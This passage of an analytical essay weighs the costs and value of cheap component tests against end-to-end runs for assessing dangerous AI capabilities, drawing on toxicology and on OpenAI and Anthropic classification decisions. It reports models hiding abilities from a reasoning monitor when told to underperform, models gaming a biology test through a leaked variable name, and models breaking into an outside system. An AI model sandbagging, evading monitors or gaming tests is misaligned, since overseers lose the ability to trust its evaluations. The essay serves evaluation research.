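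The saving depends on skipping those runs. If the developer used both tests on every model, it would make exactly the same decisions, because even after a "capable" result from a run, a model that the battery had cleared would have only a 6.6% probability of being capable. But the 1,145 extra runs would cost 6,870, slightly more than the whole saving. Reversing the order is much worse. If the developer did a run on every model and then used the battery only on those flagged, the net value would be 0.42.

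These figures use the flat hazard of 1. If the hazard instead rises with the probability of capability, as in the earlier calculation, the combined plan has a net value of 2.40. This assumes that the battery consists of written questions and has no such hazard.

### When a clean result should lead to a run

Evaluators usually move to a more demanding test after a worrying score. With the error rates in the running example, this is right only when the prior probability is fairly low.

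| Prior before either test | Best plan | Net value at one prior in the range |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2.5% | Standard safeguards, no test | 0 |
| 2.5% to 11.5% | Battery, then a run if the battery flags the model | 3.4 at 5% |
| 11.5% to 38% | Battery only | 7.3 at 20% |
| 38% to 74% | Battery, then a run if the battery clears the model | 1.4 at 60% |
| Above 74% | Stronger safeguards, no test | 0 |

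At a prior of 20%, a flag from the battery raises the probability above the run's testing band, as shown earlier, and a clean result lowers it to 2%, which is below the band. The developer should therefore act on the battery's result either way.

When the prior probability that a model has the dangerous capability is 60%, a flag from the component battery only confirms that the model needs stronger safeguards. A clean result lowers the probability to 11%, and an end-to-end run can then show whether the developer can safely drop those safeguards. Running the end-to-end test on every model with a 60% prior would waste money, as calculated earlier, but running it on the 27% that the battery clears is worthwhile.

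The boundaries depend on the assumptions. With the rising hazard, for instance, a run after a flag is the best plan only for priors between 2.7% and 7.7%.

### Errors that both tests share

So far we have assumed that the two tests err independently. In practice, the same team often writes the prompts for both, and weak prompting could make a capable model fail both. If there is a 20% chance of this, in addition to the errors already counted, then at a prior of 5% the net value of the combined plan falls from 3.40 to 2.08, and neither test alone is worth its cost.

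Most of that loss would occur even if the weak prompting affected only the run. This plan adds safeguards only when both tests flag the model, so a dangerous model is released with standard safeguards if either test misses it.

Shared errors do much more damage when the developer relies on two clean results, as it does at a prior of 60%. Only 1% of capable models pass both tests if the tests err independently, but 5% do if the run misses every capable model that the battery misses. In that case, the plan's net value drops from 1.4 to −3.0, and the developer would be better off installing the safeguards without testing.

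Toxicologists found that running more tests does not always provide much more information. *Prediction of chemical carcinogenicity in rodents from in vitro genetic toxicity assays* (1987) compared four laboratory tests on cells with the results of two-year animal studies for 73 chemicals. Each test agreed with the animal results about 60% of the time, and there was no evidence that the four complemented one another. If each test is right 60% of the time for both harmful and harmless chemicals, four independent positive results would multiply the odds of harm by about five. If the tests always gave the same result, four positives would multiply the odds by only 1.5, the same as one positive.

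An evaluation team can reduce shared errors by having different people prompt the model for each test. It can also run both tests on a model known to have the capability and check whether that model fails them for the same reason.

### When to start with the run, or skip both tests

At a prior of 5% and a battery cost of 0.5, the run should go first if it costs less than about 0.8, because that order is then cheaper overall. The battery flags 43% of models at this prior and the run flags 9%, so starting with the run leaves far fewer models for the second test.

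If a simulated network already exists, the money spent on attempts can easily stay within this limit. But the original hazard of 1 would exceed it even if the attempts were free, so starting with the run makes sense only if the network is well contained. If containment reduced the total cost of a run to 0.2, starting with the run would net 6.2 and starting with the battery 5.9. The second test need not be a battery. After a successful attack, reading the record for signs of cheating would often be more useful than asking the model more questions.

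A saturated battery is also a reason to go straight to the run. The battery described earlier flags nearly every model, and using it as the first test nets only 0.01 at a prior of 5%, compared with 0.25 for the run alone.

If the stronger safeguards cost little enough, the developer should install them without using either the battery or the run. For example, if they cost 1 instead of 20, the battery's information would be worth only 0.07 at a prior of 5%, much less than the battery's cost of 0.5.

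### Trials at fixed intervals

The two-stage plan assumes that the developer can start a run when the battery flags a model, but a laboratory trial takes too long for that. In his post for METR, Righetti therefore proposes holding trials on a regular schedule, perhaps twice a year at first and more often later. Companies would keep running benchmarks on each model between trials, and each trial would help check whether benchmark scores are a good guide to what people can do with a model. He suggests that if evidence were needed all the time, researchers could run a continuous trial, recruiting new participants as new models came out.

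A trial can improve decisions about models it never tested. Suppose it shows that the battery's false-alarm rate is 60% rather than 40%. A flag would then raise a prior probability of 5% to 7.7% instead of 11%, so a developer that could not do a run would keep standard safeguards instead of adding stronger ones.

Righetti limits the proposal to releases that a developer can reverse to a meaningful degree. Suppose a company releases a model on its own servers for 26 weeks, and a trial shows in week 13 that the model is capable. In the running example, stronger safeguards for the remaining 13 weeks would cost 10 and prevent 100 in harm. If the company had published the weights, the result would come too late to prevent any of that harm.

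He also excludes cases where the stakes between trials are intolerably high or the next trial is too far away. Withdrawing a model that helped someone start an epidemic would not undo the epidemic. To justify waiting for a trial, a company must therefore be able to withdraw the model and also expect to discover the danger before anyone does irreversible damage.

### Policies that begin with cheap tests

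METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are behind the leading ones, divides testing into two stages. A developer starts with inexpensive benchmarks of general ability and of skills related to weapons, hacking and AI research. It must begin more intensive evaluations if a model reaches any of the set scores or has had special training on chemical or biological data. In one suggested evaluation, non-experts with technical backgrounds carry out safe tasks that represent weapon-making skills, with and without the model's help.

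The developer repeats the full evaluation for any model trained with at least four times as much effective compute as the last one it evaluated, and at least every six months. The six-month rule accounts for improvements in tools and prompts, which can make an existing model more capable. OpenAI also runs its cheaper tests, the scalable evaluations, before its deep dives, but its Safety Advisory Group decides whether to order a deep dive, whereas METR's template makes the second stage automatic.

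An automatic rule stops a developer from explaining away a high score, but it can trigger a lot of unnecessary testing. If a developer used three independent batteries, each with a false-alarm rate of 40%, and escalated whenever any of them flagged a model, it would escalate 78% of harmless models.

METR's template leaves the first-stage scores blank but recommends setting them well below the level of human experts. This caution makes sense because a model that scores below them gets no second test. In the second stage, the template requires developers to try as hard to get a dangerous result as a malicious person with full access to the model might, including by retraining it on harmful tasks. The first stage requires less effort, so the low scores partly make up for weaker prompting.

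A low pass mark also flags more harmless models. In the running example, at a prior of 5%, the two-stage plan gains 0.069 if the battery catches one more percentage point of capable models, and 0.067 if it flags one fewer percentage point of harmless ones. The second gain comes mostly from avoiding runs. The developer should therefore lower the pass mark only while each step down adds at least about as many percentage points of capable models caught as of harmless models flagged. Eventually, most of the extra models flagged will be harmless.

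Raman and colleagues recommend both benchmarks and red-team evaluations, in which experts try to get dangerous help or behaviour from a model. They also want developers to examine how capabilities interact, which is hard to learn from separate benchmarks. The two-stage calculation supports running the benchmarks first and then red-teaming the models with high scores, as long as the benchmarks can still distinguish between models.

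### How toxicologists choose between quick and slow tests

Toxicologists have faced a similar choice for decades. *Moving Forward in Human Cancer Risk Assessment* (Paules, Aubrecht and colleagues, 2010) says the usual way to find out whether a substance causes cancer is to test it on cells and then give it to rodents for two years. The paper calls this combination extremely sensitive but not very specific, so the tests miss few carcinogens but raise many false alarms.

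The animal studies are too slow and expensive to use on every chemical. *Recommended approaches in the application of toxicogenomics to derive points of departure* cites an official estimate that one study uses 860 animals, costs $2 million to $4 million and takes five years. The US National Toxicology Program has averaged about 12 a year. At that rate, testing the more than 86,000 chemicals in the country's inventory would take about 7,000 years.

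In the 1980s, researchers began to ask when the tests were worth their cost. *Cost-effectiveness of short-term tests for carcinogenicity* (Omenn and Lave, 1986) argued that tests on cells were accurate enough to screen the many chemicals that nobody had properly tested. *Screening Toxic Chemicals* (1988) added that the best screening test is not necessarily the most accurate or the cheapest, because the choice also depends on the social cost of each kind of error.

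*A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty* (Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues, 2022) describes a classic early analysis of the two-year rodent study. Like the running example, the analysis used a two-by-two table. A chemical either causes cancer in humans or does not, and the rodent study is either positive or negative. The analysis found that the rodent study was not worth its cost for most chemicals.

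Hagiwara and colleagues added the cost of waiting. They compared a hypothetical quick test, which costs $5,000 and takes a year, with a slow one that costs $5 million, takes five years and leaves much less uncertainty. The table gives their results, in millions of dollars, for a chemical that might cause deaths. The regulator weighs the health benefits of reducing exposure to it against the cost.

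| | Quick test | Slow test |
|---|---|---|
| **Little known about the chemical** | | |
| Value if the result came at once | 9,817 | 11,272 |
| Loss from delay | 2,859 | 13,536 |
| Net value | 6,958 | −2,268 |
| **Some preliminary information** | | |
| Value if the result came at once | 744 | 1,384 |
| Loss from delay | 98 | 683 |
| Net value | 646 | 696 |

The slow test is better only when the regulator already has some preliminary information. When little is known, the best immediate decision is to cut exposure by 73%, so the regulator loses a lot by waiting five years. With some preliminary information, the best immediate cut is only 24%, so the regulator loses less by waiting. This suggests using a quick test first and then a slow one if the answer is still in doubt. But Hagiwara and colleagues left sequences of tests to future work, so their figures do not show how much this plan would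 save.

The ranking also depends on how much proof the regulator needs. The study's second regulator acts only when 95% sure that the risk is above a fixed limit. With the same preliminary information, the slow test is worth $1,416 million to this regulator and the quick one $168 million. The quick test leaves the regulator unable to decide 91% of the time, compared with 47% for the slow one. A company that strengthens safeguards only after firm proof of danger would get little from a weak first test, whereas a company that acts at a 10% probability of danger could use it immediately.

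The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then applied the method to two real procedures. The shorter one gives animals a chemical for five days and measures changes in their gene activity. The longer one uses the traditional two-year rodent study. Hagiwara (2023), in *Case Study Results*, gives figures for a chemical with medium exposure, in billions of dollars over 20 years for the US population.

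| | Five-day study | Two-year study |
|---|---|---|
| Time to a decision-ready result | 6 months | 8 years |
| Value if the result came at once | 133 | 143 |
| Loss from delay | 12 | 169 |
| Value after delay | 121 | −26 |

The returns that Hagiwara reports imply that the tests cost about $0.2 million and $4 million, which is too little to affect these totals.

The value is negative because the calculation has the regulator wait for the result before acting, even though the best decision without a test was already to cut exposure by 78%. If the regulator made the cut provisionally and revised it later, it would avoid most of the loss. The five-day study would probably still be the better choice, because its result could improve decisions for 19.5 of the 20 years. If the benefits built up evenly, the five-day study would be worth about 130, compared with 86 for the two-year study.

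Paoli (2023), in *Value of Information Case Study*, reports that for a regulator who weighs benefits against costs, the shorter procedure had the higher net value in all 153 scenarios. In 29 of these, its net value was still negative, so the regulator should have acted without either test. For a regulator with a fixed risk limit, the shorter procedure was better in 127 of 153 scenarios.

Drug regulators have examined when companies can skip two-year rat studies. In the *ICH S1 prospective evaluation study*, they compared predictions based on earlier evidence with the rat studies' results, and asked whether each study had added anything to the assessment of human cancer risk. According to an industry commentary, *ICH S1 prospective evaluation study and weight of evidence assessments*, the resulting guidance requires a company that wants to skip the study to show that it would add no value.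 AI evaluators could collect the same kind of evidence by recording what they would do without each end-to-end run, as well as what they expect it to find. After a few dozen runs, they would know how often a run had changed a decision, and after which battery results.

The comparison with AI is imperfect. The EPA's five-day study is a faster test on a whole animal, so it is more relevant to the balance between speed and accuracy than to the choice between component and end-to-end tests. Tests on cells are closer to a component battery. A chemical also stays the same, and a test result can remain useful for decades, whereas an AI model may have a successor within months, so delay reduces the value of an AI test even more. An AI model might also recognise a test and behave differently, which a chemical cannot do.

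Toxicologists also have more candidates to test than AI developers do. In the invented example, 1,000 quick tests cost as much as one slow test, so toxicologists with a fixed budget have good reason to compare the return per dollar. The quick test is far better by that measure, even where the slow test has the higher net value. A developer with only a few models to assess each year should usually compare net values instead, because a cheap test with an excellent return per dollar may still miss most of the possible saving.

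### Dividing a budget between parts and the whole

Engineers often have to decide how to divide a testing budget between parts and the complete system. Sankararaman and colleagues (2013) treat this as an optimisation problem. They link models of the parts to a prediction of the whole system's behaviour, estimate how much different sets of tests would reduce the uncertainty in that prediction, and choose the set that reduces it most within the budget.

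The same idea can help an AI evaluator decide which components to test. Suppose an attack has two stages. The model's success rate is between 90% and 98% on the first and between 20% and 80% on the second, so its chance of completing the attack is between 18% and 78%. If the evaluator measured the first stage precisely and found a rate of 94%, the range would still be 19% to 75%. If the evaluator instead measured the second stage precisely and found a rate of 50%, the range would shrink to 45% to 49%. The evaluator should therefore test the second stage next, even if the first is easier to measure.

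But reducing uncertainty is not always worth the money. If the evaluator would call a model capable at a 10% chance of finishing, this model meets that threshold even at the bottom of its range, so neither measurement would change the decision.

The method also needs a good model of how the parts work together. Engineers can often build one from physics and past tests. AI evaluators know much less about how an AI system will handle the hand-offs between steps, so they cannot calculate as confidently how much a component test reveals about the whole chain. They would need to spend part of the budget on complete runs of harmless tasks to learn how the system handles those hand-offs.

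## Whether end-to-end results have changed release decisions

A test result has value only if someone acts on it, whatever order the tests are run in. The calculations so far assumed that the developer always does. In practice, a developer may disregard a result because it has promised a launch date, distrusts the test, or expects a rival to release a similar model within weeks.

### The chance that the decision follows the result

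Let *r* be the probability that the decision follows the result. When it doesn't, the developer does what it would have done without a test, so the run saves nothing but still has to be paid for. The net value becomes

*r* × (value of the run) − (cost of the run).

In the running example, the run is worth 12.9 and costs 6 for a model with a prior of one in nine, so it is worthwhile only if *r* is above about 0.47 (6/12.9). If *r* is 0.5, the testing band shrinks from 4.8–23.6% to 9.0–12.7%, just as it would if the run cost twice as much. If *r* is below 0.44, the run isn't worth its cost at any prior.

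The chance that a developer acts on a result may also depend on what the result is. A cautious developer might always add safeguards after a "capable" result but drop them only one time in five after a "not capable" one. Above the action threshold of 10%, a run saves money only when the developer drops safeguards, so the run on the one-in-nine model would be worth just 2.6, and the testing band would end at 10%. A developer under commercial pressure might do the opposite and act only on results that let it drop safeguards. Below 10%, a run would then be worth nothing to that developer, because it would ignore the "capable" results that could have prevented harm.

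Rivals can affect *r* too. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if another company had already released a similar one. Releasing the model despite the test result can be consistent with the decision rule, because *H* counts only the extra harm from this release. If a rival's model cut *H* from 200 to 50, the action threshold would rise from 10% to 40%.

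OpenAI's cybersecurity classifications of GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and of Astra in September show how test results can inform a decision. OpenAI published the tests behind both classifications but did not say what it would have done without those tests, so readers have to infer whether they changed its decisions.

### GPT-5.6 stays below Critical

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers three models, all of which OpenAI rated High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's component tests could not have shown whether Sol, the most capable of the three, was Critical. Sol scored 96.7% on 63 capture-the-flag challenges that OpenAI had picked because an earlier model rarely solved them, but a High model and a Critical one could both score that well.

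OpenAI tested for the Critical level with VulnLMP, in which the model searches widely used, well-protected software, including browsers, for unknown flaws and tries to turn them into working attacks. Sol kept up research campaigns for several days, found credible flaws and in some cases gained limited control over the program's memory or behaviour, but it never built a complete working attack. It was weakest at judging which leads to pursue and how to turn a crash into something an attacker could use. OpenAI treated this as evidence that Sol had not reached the Critical level, and extended the conclusion to the two smaller models because they did worse than Sol on component tests. Extending the conclusion is a sensible way to save runs, provided the smaller models have no special strength that the component tests miss.

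Sol did complete a different end-to-end run, finishing The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step company network, in seven of ten attempts. That didn't make it Critical, because the definition requires hardened targets and the network was weakly defended. An end-to-end result can therefore be irrelevant to a threshold if the target is too easy. On Doing Life, a 23-step network with somewhat better security, Sol reached step 21 in three of ten attempts and never finished.

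Whether VulnLMP changed the decision depends on what OpenAI would have done without it. OpenAI had placed several earlier models at High, so it might have done the same with Sol, in which case the clean result confirmed the existing plan. The test could still have been worth running, because a complete attack would have forced OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards, and a test's value has to be judged before anyone knows the result. Alternatively, without VulnLMP, OpenAI might have said that it could not rule out Critical, as it said of Astra a month later. The clean result would then have saved OpenAI weeks of work and delay.

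### What the July incident implies about GPT-5.6

OpenAI published the system card on 9 July, the same day its models, including Sol, first broke into an outside system during the Hugging Face incident. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes much of the activity to a "highly capable, internal-only research model", so the incident is stronger evidence about that model than about Sol. It is unclear how far Sol would have got alone.

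The incident still exposes a gap in the case for placing Sol below Critical. VulnLMP mainly tests whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws, which is only one of the two routes to Critical. Breaking into a company's network is closer to the second route, a new kind of attack on a hardened target. The best evidence on that route was Doing Life, where Sol came within two steps of the end. However, a break-in at a technology company doesn't prove that the systems involved were hardened.

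Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI had put the probability that Sol was Critical at 5% after the clean VulnLMP result. If a Critical model was twice as likely as a High one to play the part Sol did in the incident, the probability would rise to 9.5%, and if it was three times as likely, to 13.6%. The action threshold in the running example lies between these two figures, so this small difference in interpretation would decide whether Sol needed stronger safeguards.

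OpenAI did not change Sol's level after the incident, and still described it as High on 7 August. But the incident led OpenAI to introduce new monitoring, which covers Sol as well as stronger models.

The public release may have been reasonable even if the classification was wrong. Based on retrospective tests of this one known attack, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. OpenAI also built decoy targets into simulated versions of the hardest ExploitGym tasks. Without its production safeguards, Sol went after the decoys in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. These figures measure what a model tends to do, which VulnLMP was not designed to measure.

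The clearest mistake was underestimating what the unreleased model could do. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the company was not monitoring the model for this reason. An end-to-end run could not have corrected the estimate in time, because OpenAI had to decide how closely to watch the model before the test began.

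### Astra reaches Critical

On the night of 6 August, after several days of evaluations and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a Critical classification for Astra. It tightened its controls at once and began monitoring every use of Astra with tools. It confirmed the classification on 1 September.

By then OpenAI had replaced its capture-the-flag set and VulnLMP with newer automated tests and expert-supervised attacks. Its system card for Astra compares the model with Sol on several tests, two of which Irregular ran.

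| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Working out how programs function without their source code, best of four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Breaking software similar to what OpenAI uses to contain models | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber, attacks on current software and devices | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Long attack scenarios, solved at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

In July, Irregular had reported scores of 19 of 197 and 7 of 11 for Sol on the last two tests, so the scores in this table should be compared only with each other.

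Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known flaws in a browser component. OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of these flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then exploited a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better than Sol on this version too, and found two previously unknown flaws during the test.

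The expert-led tests came closest to the Critical definition. The experts could supervise Astra for safety and check its results, but could not give it ideas or steer its research. Astra took 29 hours to build a complete attack on a browser. The experts then found that this copy lacked some of the browser's usual protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also took no more than 12 hours to find a way to gain full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

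OpenAI based its conclusion on the investigation as a whole and did not single out one result. The expert-led attacks were probably the most important evidence, because most of the automated tests used known flaws, simplified targets or puzzles. The evidence was mixed, and OpenAI chose the more cautious reading. The definition refers to "many" hardened systems, but the experts reported success on two. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of its seven hardest challenges.

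Sol's failure to build a complete attack in VulnLMP kept it below Critical. This result would be more convincing if Astra had succeeded on the same test, which would have shown that VulnLMP could detect Astra's ability. OpenAI retired the test, so the result has no such check, and the test's detection rate remains unknown.

OpenAI's announcements do not say when the browser and operating-system attacks took place. The attacks may have prompted the new controls if they came before 7 August. If they came later, the controls were already in place, and the attacks' success could only have confirmed that OpenAI should keep them. If Astra had failed, OpenAI could have returned it to High and relaxed some of the controls.

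OpenAI also had no detailed plan for handling a Critical model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 policy, pointed out that the policy set a threshold for Critical but did not yet specify the response. OpenAI had to work out much of that response in August. *r* is hard to estimate in advance when a policy leaves the response open.

The Critical classification affected the safeguards, timing and extent of access for Astra, but it didn't stop the release. In December 2025, Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* had described Critical as the level at which models are unsafe to release publicly. OpenAI released Astra two days after confirming that it was Critical. Only a limited group of testers could use its full cyber abilities at first, as Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber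 capabilities*. Some of the delay came from a two-week training pause, which was OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident, not to the classification.

### Treating a model as dangerous before anyone has shown that it is

For more than three weeks in August, OpenAI treated Astra as possibly Critical. This is *precautionary classification*, in which a developer acts as though a model has crossed a capability threshold because it cannot show that the model hasn't.

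OpenAI has rated several generations of models High in biology as a precaution. It did so for all three GPT-5.6 models, the first time it had given smaller models that rating in any area, and for Astra in September. The question sets behind these decisions are becoming less informative. Sol scored lower than the older GPT-5.5 on two of them, which OpenAI thinks could be noise in tests that models have nearly mastered. It is considering retiring both.

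OpenAI also planned ahead in cybersecurity. Its models' scores on a capture-the-flag exercise rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for another model in November. In December, according to Axios, the company was planning and evaluating "as though each new model could reach 'high'". Scores were rising so fast that if OpenAI had waited for firm proof that a model had reached that level, it could have lacked safeguards when it needed them.

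Once a developer treats a model as High, another test of whether it is High can only justify relaxing the safeguards, since a "capable" result would leave them in place. The run's value therefore depends on how likely the developer is to relax them after a "not capable" result. In the running example, that probability has to be at least 48% for the run to be worthwhile if the prior is 12%, and at least 75% if the prior is 20%.

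Developers also have a growing reason not to trust a clean result. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection, a monitor reading the model's reasoning caught it less than 11% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for Sol. The experiment does not show that Astra would do this unprompted. But if a capable model had a 10% chance of successfully hiding its ability, the run's value at a prior of 20% would fall from 8.0 to 5.1, which is less than its cost even if the developer always acts on the result.

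### Claude Opus 4 and Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic's policy in May 2025 required stronger protections, called ASL-3, unless the company had determined that a model was "sufficiently far below" the capability threshold. Anthropic had determined this for Claude Sonnet 3.7, while warning that the next models might be different. It had not done so for Claude Opus 4, so the policy required the protections. A test could still have changed the decision, because Anthropic left open the option of removing the protections later.

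Nine months later, Anthropic was still unsure how much biological risk its models posed. When it introduced a new version of its policy in February 2026, it described a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it couldn't argue strongly that the risk was low, but it couldn't argue strongly that the risk was high either. A large laboratory trial that Anthropic supported didn't settle the question, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended.

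Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, commits the company to "maintain or improve on" the ASL-3 protections against known chemical and biological weapons. Specific measures may change, but the protections as a whole must remain at least as robust. If Anthropic keeps this commitment, a clean result from a laboratory trial can no longer lead it to weaken the overall protections, so *r* is close to zero for this decision.

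The policy changed in the other direction for more advanced capabilities. Anthropic used to commit to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. It now separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and has said it will follow the stricter industry recommendations when it is confident its relevant competitors are doing so. It argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace of development. A "capable" result at a higher threshold may therefore lead to fewer new precautions than it would have under the old policy.

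*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, argues that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. This is a fair point about *r*, since a strict rule that the company would abandon under pressure gives a test little value. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, which would lower *r* across the industry.

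### Arguments for and against precaution

Precautionary classification lets a developer apply safeguards on the day a model becomes worrying, while a laboratory trial takes months. It also avoids the hazard of running the trial, and it follows from the rule that a developer should install safeguards when they cost less than finding out whether they are needed. One of Anthropic's reasons for it was that it gives the company practice in using the safeguards. A company that waits for proof may find that its safeguards don't work when it first needs them.

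The main argument against it is that much of the burden falls on users. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, even for some work with no obvious connection to security. If the classification is wrong, users face this friction for no benefit, and it recurs with every new model. In the running example, five releases with unnecessary safeguards would waste 100.

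This repetition can make a test worthwhile even when the test is unlikely to change any one decision. With a prior of 12% and only a 20% chance that the developer will act on the result, a run saves about 2.5 per release. If the result applied equally well to five releases, it would save 12.4 in total, about twice the run's cost. But a clean result for one model is weaker evidence about a more capable successor, as Anthropic found with its laboratory trial.

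A precautionary label also does not show how strong the evidence is. OpenAI's High rating in biology could apply to a model with a 15% chance of being capable or one with a 95% chance. A hospital, a regulator or a rival that needs to make its own decision cannot tell which. If the label never changes, the developer has little reason to pay for better evidence.

Precaution is still right whenever the probability is above the action threshold and a better test would cost more than it could save. The argument about concealed evidence is a reason for developers to change what they publish. They could state the probability behind each classification and the result that would lead them to reverse it. If no result would, they should say so, so that outsiders can see that any further test at that level has a purpose other than deciding whether to reverse the classification.

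### Results that other people use

One such purpose is to inform other decision-makers. Suppose a run cannot change the developer's decision, but a regulator and a rival company each face a similar decision about a similar model, with a prior of 12%. If each has a 30% chance of acting on the result, the run is worth 2 × 0.3 × 12.4, or 7.4, to society, which is more than its cost of 6. The developer would still lose money if it paid for the run alone, so governments or industry groups may have to fund it.

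Governments increasingly have decisions to make about AI. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that GPT-5.6 was at first available only to partners that the US government had approved. OpenAI has explained how its safety practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice, and said in August that it would work with government agencies to test Astra. Anthropic plans to identify the most worrying routes to new kinds of chemical and biological weapons and to give policymakers recommendations for early detection and response.

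But governments may not act on what they learn. Anthropic noted that governments had acted slowly on AI safety over three years in which AI advanced rapidly. A developer that justifies an expensive trial by its value to governments should therefore be able to name the decision that the trial might change. Rivals who are told the results might strengthen their own safeguards, but they might also learn that a dangerous capability is achievable and try to match it.

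Some of the benefit to outsiders doesn't depend on a policy decision. When Astra found unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system, OpenAI had it write reports and propose repairs, and sent the findings to the organisations that maintain the software. Each repair protects users even if the attack doesn't change Astra's classification. A component test built from known flaws produces few benefits of this kind, and a simulated network produces almost none. The calculation should subtract this benefit from the run's cost.

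### Preparing for the next threshold

A run that cannot change a model's present level may still show how close the model is to the next one. VulnLMP left Sol at High, but it also showed that Sol could gain limited, though not full, control of a program through a flaw that GPT-5.5 had found and could use only to crash it. A developer that saw this in July had reason to prepare for a model that could gain full control.

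Usually, though, it is better to test for the next threshold directly. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being High and an 8% chance of being Critical, and the losses at each level are the same as in the running example. A run that tests for Critical is then worth 10.6, while one that tests for High is worth nothing.

In biology, OpenAI is starting to work this way. It held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists, and is developing four detailed scenarios for how a Critical model might be misused. It also tested Astra on four sets of prediction tasks, three of them new. In one, the model predicted how well proteins from newly studied bat coronaviruses would let a harmless test virus enter cells. Astra stayed below the indicative threshold on all four. OpenAI says these thresholds are hard to set, and it based three of them partly on a survey of 14 experts. The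 tasks are also component tests, so a high score would not show whether the model could help someone carry out a whole project. OpenAI will need an end-to-end test to find that out, and it would do better to design one before a model's scores make the question urgent.

### Checking the component battery

An end-to-end run can also show whether component tests still distinguish between capability levels. Sol nearly completed OpenAI's capture-the-flag set but failed to build a full attack on hardened software, whereas Astra built two. A near-perfect score on the set was therefore compatible with both outcomes. Two models are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that this set no longer separates High models from Critical ones.

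A developer can find some faults in a test by reading transcripts, which costs far less than a laboratory trial and so should come first. One of OpenAI's biology tests gave models groups of five proteins and asked which would bind to a target, without telling them that only one in each group did. When OpenAI read the transcripts, it found that some versions of the model had worked this out from a variable name in the test's software that contained "single_true". OpenAI retired the test partly for this reason.

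If a developer does use end-to-end runs to check its battery, it shouldn't limit them to models that the battery flags. Those runs show how many flags are correct, but they can't reveal a dangerous model that the battery missed. Testing cleared models at random would be slow. In the earlier calculation, the battery clears 1,145 of the 2,000 models, and only five of those 1,145 are capable. A developer would need an average of 229 runs for each capable model it included, and the runs would miss a fifth of those capable models. It would learn more by giving the battery to models that have already completed an end-to-end run, such as Astra in cybersecurity, and counting how many the battery fails to flag.
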